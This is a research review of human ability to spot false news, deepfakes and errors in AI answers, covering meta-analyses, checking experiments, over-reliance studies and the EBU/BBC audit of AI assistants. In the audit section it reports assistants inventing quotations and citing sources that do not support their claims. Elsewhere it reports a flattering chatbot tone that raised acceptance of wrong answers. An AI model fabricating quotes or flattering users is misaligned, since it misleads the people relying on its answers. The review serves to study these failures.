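The best measurements of how well people tell good items from bad ones come from experiments in which participants judge items without help from a search engine, program or colleague. In most of these experiments, participants either rate the accuracy of news headlines or decide whether an AI system made a photo, video, voice recording or text. People do fairly well at the first task and much worse at the second.

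### True and false news

The largest summary of the first task is *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In a typical experiment, each participant rated the accuracy of about 20 headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. True headlines got higher average ratings than false ones in 298 of the 303 effects. The pooled difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.22). Cohen's d here compares average ratings, whereas the d' of signal detection theory requires individual judgements. Pfänder and Altay had those for only 22 articles, where d' led to the same main findings.

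On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the average rating, not weighted by sample size, was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. Participants were 0.40 away from the ideal rating on true news and 0.36 away on false news, so they erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. The pooled size of this scepticism bias was 0.32 standard deviations. About 80% of individuals rated true news above false news, and 59% leaned towards scepticism.

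Because most of the news people see is true, even a small bias towards doubt can make them reject many true stories. Suppose someone reads 1,000 stories, 50 of them false, after taking a course that makes them reject an extra 10% of both true and false stories. They would reject 5 more false stories and 95 more true ones. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that some media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games may work partly in this way. Such a course would look successful in a study that measured only belief in false items, so they recommend testing every intervention on true items too.

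The results also depend on which headlines researchers choose. Most of the false headlines came from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so a fact-checker had already thought them worth checking. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and participants rated them soon afterwards. In those studies (10,170 participants, all in the United States), discernment was lower and the bias was reversed, with people erring more by believing false news than by doubting true news.

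I think these three papers are the better guide to errors in AI-retrieved information. False news tends to be more slanted, surprising or disgusting than true news, and readers can notice this. A false claim in an AI Overview that Artemis II orbits the Moon has none of these features. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because the researchers had asked them about accuracy, and nobody asks people about that as they scroll through search results.

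### Human and machine-made content

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, reviewed 56 papers on the second task, with 86,155 participants. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated content that someone creates to pass as real, including text. The preprint of the review, *As good as chance*, gives these results:

| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | Confidence interval |
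|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Image | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| All | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Every interval includes 50%, the score that guessing would give on an even mix of real and fake items. The intervals also overlap so much that the ranking of the media is uncertain. A second measure in the preprint puts people's chance of spotting a deepfake at only 39%. If both figures hold for an even mix, people judged roughly 72% of the real items correctly, so they mistook fakes for real items more often than the reverse. The news experiments found the opposite bias.

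A later meta-analysis by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. They found an accuracy of 56.1%, which they describe as above chance. Diel and colleagues found a similar accuracy, 55.54%, but describe it as chance level because their interval reaches below 50%. In practical terms the two results agree, with people judging about 56 of every 100 items correctly, compared with 50 expected from guessing. Stockner and colleagues also found that people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones.

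Both meta-analyses include many older generators. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 but did not pool them because they differed too much. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above 50%: all three for voice, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. Medical school admissions readers correctly judged 56% of personal statements, and surgeons correctly judged 54% of full-length manuscripts.

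The count for text probably slightly understates how well people did. Ramos calculated each interval from the number of raters and ignored how many items each rater judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but the interval for two raters is so wide that the study doesn't count as above chance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. This need not contradict the good results for voice, because a listener can agree that a recording sounds like a particular person and still suspect that a machine made it.

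Another synthesis, by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, examines how believable people find AI-generated misinformation. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies found AI-generated false text more credible than earlier studies did, while scepticism towards visual fakes grew. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the IPIE, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that people are becoming harder to fool with AI images.

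That conclusion also requires measuring how people judge real images. If people have come to doubt all images, they will believe fewer fakes without having become better at spotting them. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated video clips. The participants labelled 36% of the real footage as AI-generated.

### Why the two tasks give different results

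Readers can judge whether a headline is true by comparing it with what they already know, but knowing about politics or medicine helps far less in deciding whether a machine wrote a sentence. Developers also build generators to imitate human work, so clues to an item's origin tend to disappear as the generators improve, while a false claim still conflicts with the facts however well a machine words it.

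Truth and origin can also vary independently, as when a synthetic voice reads out a correct weather forecast. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested combinations of the two in a survey across 27 European countries. Each participant rated eight headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four written by AI and four by people. Half of the eight were false. Participants rated the false headlines as less accurate, but whether a person or a machine had written them made very little difference.

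This result fits poorly with Valenzuela and Herasimenka's statement that people now often find false machine-written text more credible than truthful information. It shows that people can still tell true from false when an AI wrote the text. But eight short headlines about one war can't settle the matter, and longer text gives a model more room to persuade.

Readers of an AI Overview already know that a machine wrote it, so for AI-retrieved information the second task applies mainly to the sources, for instance when an assistant cites a video that may be synthetic. The 55.54% figure is evidence about whether people can judge authenticity by eye, not about how many false claims they would catch in an AI answer.

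### Half-fake tests and the age of the generators

In many deepfake experiments, half of the items are fake. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare new fakes with older kinds. About 118 student volunteers watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. They caught 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which were made with earlier methods such as face swapping. They correctly identified 73–76% of the real clips in each collection.

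Participants flagged 52.6% of the fake clips and 24.0% of the real ones. Someone who could not tell the clips apart would flag both at the same rate. Overall accuracy was about 64%, and d' was about 0.77, compared with 1.35 for the easier of the two older collections. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the 52.6%, which is a hit rate, as barely above chance and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore".

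When LTX 2.3 animated a still image, participants flagged the clip as AI-generated 25.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate for real footage. Clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, released only two months before LTX 2.3, were the easiest to detect, and participants caught 76.5% of them.

The generator's age is a weak guide to how convincing its output is. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators dating from 2020 to 2025 and found that the newer ones were not always harder to spot. The method of generation doesn't reliably predict the result either. Sarfraz and colleagues found that clips animated from a still image were the easiest fakes to detect, with 79% caught, while text-to-video clips were the hardest, at 43%. But in the DF26 experiment, clips animated from a still image had the two lowest hit rates. An average over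 several generators can hide one whose output people cannot detect at all.

An even mix of real and fake clips also makes a flag look more reliable than it would be where fakes are rarer. If 1% of clips were fake, a viewer with the DF26 hit and false-alarm rates who judged 10,000 clips would catch about 53 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 2,376 real clips, so about 2% of the flags would be right. This assumes that the viewer's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when fakes are rarer. Shykula and colleagues did not tell participants how many clips were fake, yet most participants called about half of the clips real.

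People also do worse when nobody tells them to look for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos of Tom Cruise, and for some of them one video was a deepfake. Without a warning, those who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice anything odd than those who didn't. When warned that at least one video was fake, 78.4% still failed to identify the deepfake as the only fake. Among those who chose a single video, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Similarly, in a small text experiment described by Ramos, people who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

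### What training adds

In Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis, accuracy was 65.14% in experiments that tried to improve detection, and Stockner and colleagues give 62.2% for faces. The first figure combines results from training with results from other methods, including help from AI programs and videos altered to exaggerate a fake's distortions. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 earlier studies and found that interventions had mixed results.

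In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found that feedback had a surprisingly small effect on how well people spotted fake videos. They showed 110 people 40 videos, gave the right answer after each judgement, and then showed the same 40 videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.30% to 67.98% with videos from one collection and from 59.52% to 68.16% with videos from another, though a participant who remembered every answer would have scored 100%. Participants missed fewer fakes without raising more false alarms, but they also changed some right answers to wrong ones. Since nobody saw new videos in the second round, the experiment can't show whether they had learned to spot fakes in general.

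Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results when they taught participants to look for specific flaws, such as hair that merges with skin. Accuracy rose in most conditions, and it had not fallen significantly when 342 of the participants took another test five months later. Training on the flaws of one generator usually produced larger gains than general training, but reviewers rarely know which generator might have made a suspicious photo.

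Such training can also go out of date when newer generators stop making the errors people learned to spot. Guo and colleagues examined 100 images from each generator and found malformed teeth in 20–50% of those from two older models, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD. They found no malformed teeth in images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5.

### Why people misjudge an item

One likely cause is fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Psychologists have found that easily processed statements tend to feel true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and Hashmi and colleagues cite research in which people judged repeated statements as more truthful even when they were false. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so their errors should also tend to feel true. The evidence from AI output is indirect. Ramos notes that evaluators often rated AI-written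 applications and manuscripts above human ones, but these ratings don't separate fluency from other differences in the writing. Hashmi and colleagues repeated deepfakes but also gave feedback, so the effect of repetition alone is unknown.

Prior belief affects how readily people doubt a claim more than how well they tell true claims from false ones. Pfänder and Altay compared headlines that suited a participant's politics with headlines that didn't, using 31 samples. Discernment, or sensitivity in signal detection terms, was about the same for both. The scepticism bias, which reflects the criterion, was −0.20 for congenial news, which is not clearly different from zero, and 0.58 for uncongenial news. Nearly all of those headlines came from real news items rather than from AI systems. The survey by Stefkovics and Gere included AI-written headlines and found that ideology and trust were related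 to how people rated headlines in general.

People may also look for the wrong cues, or for cues that are no longer there. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, found no single visual strategy that reliably separated synthetic faces from real ones. A fake that looks real to people can still contain traces that programs can detect. The LTX clips that participants in the DF26 experiment could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for programs. Three programs scored about 80 on them, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation.

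Hashmi and colleagues tested overconfidence on AI-generated media by asking participants to rate their overall confidence at the end of the experiment. Average confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than accuracy. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly judged 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but their average confidence was nearly the same for both (3.57 and 3.56). If reviewers ask a colleague to check only the items they feel unsure about, many fakes will therefore not get a second review.

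### Rare targets and tired reviewers

The experiments on media are short compared with a reviewer's working day. Research on vigilance, which studies how well people stay attentive while watching for occasional signals, suggests that they find rare signals less often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A claim on a page also stays in view, so visual search is the closer comparison.

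People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the effect in searches for road hazards and skin lesions, and Evans and colleagues found it among radiologists at work.

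People can easily miss a rare kind of target even when they spot most others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who catches most wrong dates might still miss a fabricated dataset because fabricated datasets are much rarer.

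One explanation for missing rare targets is that people's minds wander when they seldom find anything. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of the rare targets to it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that failed, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together.

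No published experiment appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect on AI-written claims, citations or deepfakes at a base rate of 1% or 2%. Even the Tom Cruise experiment had one fake in five. Judging a claim also differs from searching an image, because a false claim has no distinctive appearance and the reader has to understand it before doubting it. The search experiments therefore can't show how many more errors people would miss when errors are rare.

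## Experiments and surveys on how people check AI answers

People searching an X-ray or judging a video clip have only the image to go on. Someone who doubts an AI answer can usually open its source, read an extract from it, or ask an AI system to explain the answer. These aids differ in how long they take to use and how many errors they help people catch.

### The CSIRO experiment

The most direct comparison comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons and colleagues recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked them to judge answers that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, on the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Each participant judged 15 answers, of which 30% were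 wrong on average.

Three groups of 54 people each received a different kind of support. The first group could open and search the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third read a language model's explanation of the answer. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
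|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. For every 100 answers in the explanation group, 30 were wrong. Participants accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. They must therefore have accepted about 68.7 of the 70 right answers and 17.8 of the 30 wrong ones, so they caught about 12 errors.

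Overall accuracy hides this weakness because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. For every 100 answers, the explanation group accepted about ten more wrong answers than the full-article group but rejected about five fewer right ones, so its accuracy was about five points lower. The explanation group's poorer detection of wrong answers was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the three groups were not.

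Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if wrong answers were rarer. If 2% of answers were wrong and each group's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be right about 97% of the time, the full-article group 91% and the passage group 84%. The explanation group would have the highest accuracy but would miss about 119 of the 200 wrong answers in every 10,000.

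In signal detection terms, the groups differed mainly in response bias (c), which was 0.35 with the full article, 0.07 with passages and 1.15 with explanations. Sensitivity (d') was about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, respectively. These are rough estimates from group averages, and the d' for explanations is especially uncertain because that group rejected so few right answers. Still, they suggest that explanations made people much more reluctant to flag answers but had little effect on how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

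The participants were unaware of this. Their average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. Participants in the explanation group rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although all three groups judged the same answers.

The wording of the experiment probably made the explanations look worse than necessary. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but their prompt told the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and a participant who followed the explanations would have caught an error only in those cases. A model told to look for errors might have helped more.

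In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues also found that the effect of support depended on the kind of answer. For short answers, such as a location, accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with explanations. The passage group was also less accurate on these than the full-article group, but not significantly so. This could be because three paragraphs may not contain every threat that an article mentions.

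The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept the explanations. The experiment also used planted errors, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which anyone who finds the right sentence will notice. An assistant that misreads a source can make a much subtler error, like the AI Overview that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon. All three groups might have caught fewer errors of that kind.

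Irons and colleagues also excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the support. That was reasonable for comparing the three kinds of support, but it means the results apply only to cases where participants looked at it.

### What people say and what they do

Most people who use AI say they check its answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The survey included an open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes, but only 117 (13%) said they always did. The 669 make up 45% of the whole sample, but that figure underestimates checking among AI users because about 37% of the sample did not use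 generative AI.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates asked nine AI systems questions and judged whether the answers were accurate. The instructions didn't mention references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These rates don't mean that fewer than a quarter of the students ever looked at a reference.

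Both results can be true. If 75 out of 100 people check one answer in five and the other 25 never check, 75% can honestly say they check sometimes, even though the group as a whole checks only 15% of the answers.

The two studies also counted different actions. Many of the survey's respondents said they compared an AI answer with a search engine or another website, and a count of clicks on references doesn't include those checks. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) shows how much such a count can miss. Its experiment gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it, and used a browser extension to record every page they opened. Participants consulted at least one outside source for more than 60% of the questions, but only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from links the chatbot had supplied.

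That experiment probably encouraged checking. Each question had a web search button, participants earned a little extra for accuracy, and most people who started the survey left when they learned that they would have to install the extension. Survey answers may also overstate checking, because people like to appear careful. Hovers could overstate or understate it, because a cursor may only be passing over a link, and someone can read a source's name without hovering. Ouyang and Narechania's rates are also very uncertain because they come from only 12 students.

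How often people check matters less than whether they check the answers that are wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Participants were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. In the survey, 99 people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who do this will skip errors that look plausible.

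If someone checks one answer in five regardless of its quality, even good support doesn't help much. At the CSIRO passage group's hit rate of 81%, that person would catch about 16% of the wrong answers.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Over-reliance, called automation bias in older research, means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The CSIRO explanation group accepted about 59% of the wrong answers.

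One cause is effort, since people often use AI to save time and checking takes some of that time back. A respondent in Kelley and colleagues' survey said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others said they used AI only for unimportant things, or had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the answers. The CSIRO results also fit effort as a cause, because the explanation group's higher acceptance was mainly of long answers, which take the most work to check.

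When someone saves time at work by using AI, a colleague may have to do the checking. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe colleagues who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15–30 minutes and then send it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. They estimate that the writer of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Some reviewers can't keep up and let things through. This is an opinion piece that draws on a panel discussion, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

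Trust is another cause. Yazan and colleagues had their chatbot give wrong answers to three of the six questions. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot may have raised some of the ratings.

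Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong, so distrust doesn't solve the problem. Knowledge of AI seems more useful, because participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right. They didn't check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found.

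A chatbot's tone may also affect whether people accept its answers. Half of the participants got a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of people with the neutral chatbot. Their odds of agreeing with a right answer were also higher, by a factor of 1.9, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but it may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, since people who rejected its answer could still choose another wrong option.

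Other evidence on tone points in a different direction. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI answers, including one by Pak and colleagues titled *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. Politeness and warmth are not the same, but together the two results make it hard to say that a friendlier chatbot is always riskier.

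A less obvious form of over-reliance is asking a chatbot to check its own answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send the chatbot further messages and less likely to open other sources. This method has the same weakness as any two checks that tend to miss the same errors. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the right answer was a tigress from Champawat. If a model's first answer doesn't account for the words "single" and "man-eating", its second may well not either.

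Participants who sent the chatbot more messages were slightly more accurate overall, perhaps because it could run a new web search. But the benefit was not statistically significant when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting a different AI system, because participants who did so tended to be more accurate. In their analysis, people who consulted more AI sources than others were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, because people who look for a second AI opinion may simply be better at this kind of task.

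### When checking misleads

Several studies from 2024 had already found that a check can make people worse at judging what is true. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks by a language model. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

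That model is now several generations old, and a later chatbot has helped people much more. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, had participants discuss news items with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Accuracy on those items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. This result neither replicates nor refutes the 2024 study, because Rani and colleagues had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it misjudged, which made its guidance much more reliable than a real assistant's would be. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. In both studies, people tended to follow the AI, which helps them only when it is right.

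A 2024 comparison of ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia passages led to a similar conclusion. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people given the explanations checked claims faster than people given the passages and about as accurately overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT was wrong. The later CSIRO experiment showed much the same pattern with a different model and task.

According to Yazan and colleagues, five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that searching online to evaluate news made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results. A search that uses the wording of a false story can easily return other pages that repeat it.

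Yazan and colleagues' own results are consistent with this but much less alarming. The number of ordinary web pages that participants opened had no clear relation to their accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. One possible reason is that the researchers picked questions on which web pages disagree and took the wrong options from misleading search results. For a question about the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right, some pages support Estonia in 2000 and others France in 2009. Searching should be more useful for questions that reliable sources answer clearly. The study also used a quiz rather than fresh news stories, so it can't show whether the 2024 finding would hold today.

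### Interface changes that helped

The CSIRO experiment gives the clearest measure of what changing the interface can achieve. People shown passages took 7.6 seconds longer per answer than people shown AI explanations, but caught about twice as many of the wrong answers (81% compared with 41%). They took 12.8 seconds (28%) less than people shown the full article, with no sign that they caught fewer wrong answers. However, they rejected 16% of right answers, compared with 9% in the full-article group.

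Checking 10,000 answers an hour would take about 127 reviewers with full articles, 92 with passages and 71 with explanations. An organisation that chose explanations over passages would need 21 fewer reviewers but would miss about three times as many errors. For most purposes, passages with a link to the full document for longer answers would be the better choice, although Irons and colleagues did not test that combination.

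Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the job the software takes over. Passages spare people the search for evidence but leave the decision to them. An explanation comes with a verdict, and people who see a verdict tend to stop examining the evidence. One suggestion is to have the model argue for and against each answer. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

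Blanchard and colleagues describe a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on AI answers, both right and wrong. Source citations and visible inconsistencies within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. They think citations help by making answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

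General warnings seem to have little effect. In a randomised trial covered by the same review, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how readily medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Lack of awareness is probably not the main problem. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents already thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. They disliked vague reminders and preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", but the survey didn't measure whether either kind of message led anyone to check.

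More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people who were told in which situations an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. An assistant could similarly mark dosages or dates if it often gets those wrong, but somebody has to find out where it fails and update the warning whenever the model changes.

Some changes to how AI answers are presented reduce over-reliance only by making people more doubtful of all answers, including correct ones. An experiment with 400 people tested three such changes: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least sure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after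 relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after rejecting good advice.

Blanchard and colleagues mostly report the direction of these effects and not their size, so the effects are hard to rank against the gain from passages. They also point out that most of the studies measured only whether people relied on an answer. Someone may reject a wrong answer because they checked it or because they generally dislike AI, but only the habit of checking will help them accept the next answer if it is right.

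### Skill after a month of AI help

AI help could also leave people less able to judge information without it, as Gan and Gan assume in their model. Rani and colleagues' month-long experiment is one of the few attempts to measure this in real people.

Each participant had three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four news items on their own, two of which were fake. They then discussed the items with the chatbot for up to nine rounds, and it tried to persuade them of the right answer if they had started out wrong. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, then judged new ones without help.

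Once the chatbot was no longer available, participants' accuracy on new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The whole fall came from participants accepting more fake items, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a decline in their ability to tell real from fake than a shift towards believing everything, which would have raised accuracy on real items.

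The fall is large, but it may not measure lost skill. Each participant judged only about four new items per session, so a fall of 15.3 points means an average of about 0.6 more wrong answers per session. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 24 points. The analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, because 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. The statistical model adjusts for differences between participants but not between items, so harder items in week 4 could explain part of the fall.

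The most serious gap is that nobody did the same tasks without AI. Participants may have become tired or bored over three 40-minute sessions, which would have affected the last items in each session most. Their accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain some of the steeper fall after AI use and that people seemed to recover between sessions.

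The title of Rani and colleagues' paper, which refers to building no lasting discernment, is therefore better supported than the abstract's stronger claim that AI may degrade people's abilities. A month of conversations with an accurate chatbot produced no measurable improvement in unaided judgement. Many participants thought otherwise, and the researchers classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical people who came to believe that the AI was teaching them.

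The risk of losing skill is still worth taking seriously, especially for professionals who make the same kind of judgement every day. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool for it. Judging news as a paid volunteer is very different from that kind of work, and four weeks is short compared with a career.

How the chatbot teaches may also matter. On fake items, participants whose conversations included more guiding questions from the AI tended to do better afterwards without help (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse while the AI was present. This might mean that people learn more when they have to work out the answer themselves. But Rani and colleagues examined 21 conversation strategies, and this correlation only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), so it could easily be due to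 chance. To test the idea, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that gives answers, or no chatbot.

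## Audits of AI assistants that search the web

Auditors measure how often deployed assistants fail by asking them a fixed list of questions and grading the answers. The failure rates they report for questions about news and politics range from 10% to 90%, largely because the auditors chose different questions and defined failure differently.

### The EBU and BBC audit

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers did not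 pick them for difficulty. The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to optional local ones, but the main results cover only the shared questions.

Journalists called a factual problem "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied a similar standard to sourcing, context and other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%). In total, 81% of answers had a significant or minor problem.

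The products differed widely. This table shows the share of answers with each kind of significant issue. Some of the figures are calculated from the audit's raw counts. The quotes column covers only answers that contained a quote.

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Direct quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
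| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest significant factual errors, although it had the most minor ones. The sourcing criterion was whether the cited source supported the claims, and an answer with no links failed it. Many of Gemini's answers were therefore hard to check but not badly wrong. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. The headline of EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts misrepresentation at 45%, which is too strong because a missing link doesn't misrepresent anything.

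Out-of-date information was one of the most common factual problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was authentic and supported the claim, which had been true almost 20 years earlier.

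Some quotations were invented. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotes that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third. Apart from sourcing, assistants did worst on fast-moving or detailed stories. Significant issues appeared in 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup.

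The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over six months. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Part of the improvement may come from easier questions. Coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing the questions earlier, so fewer were about stories that were still developing. But the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made improvement harder to see.

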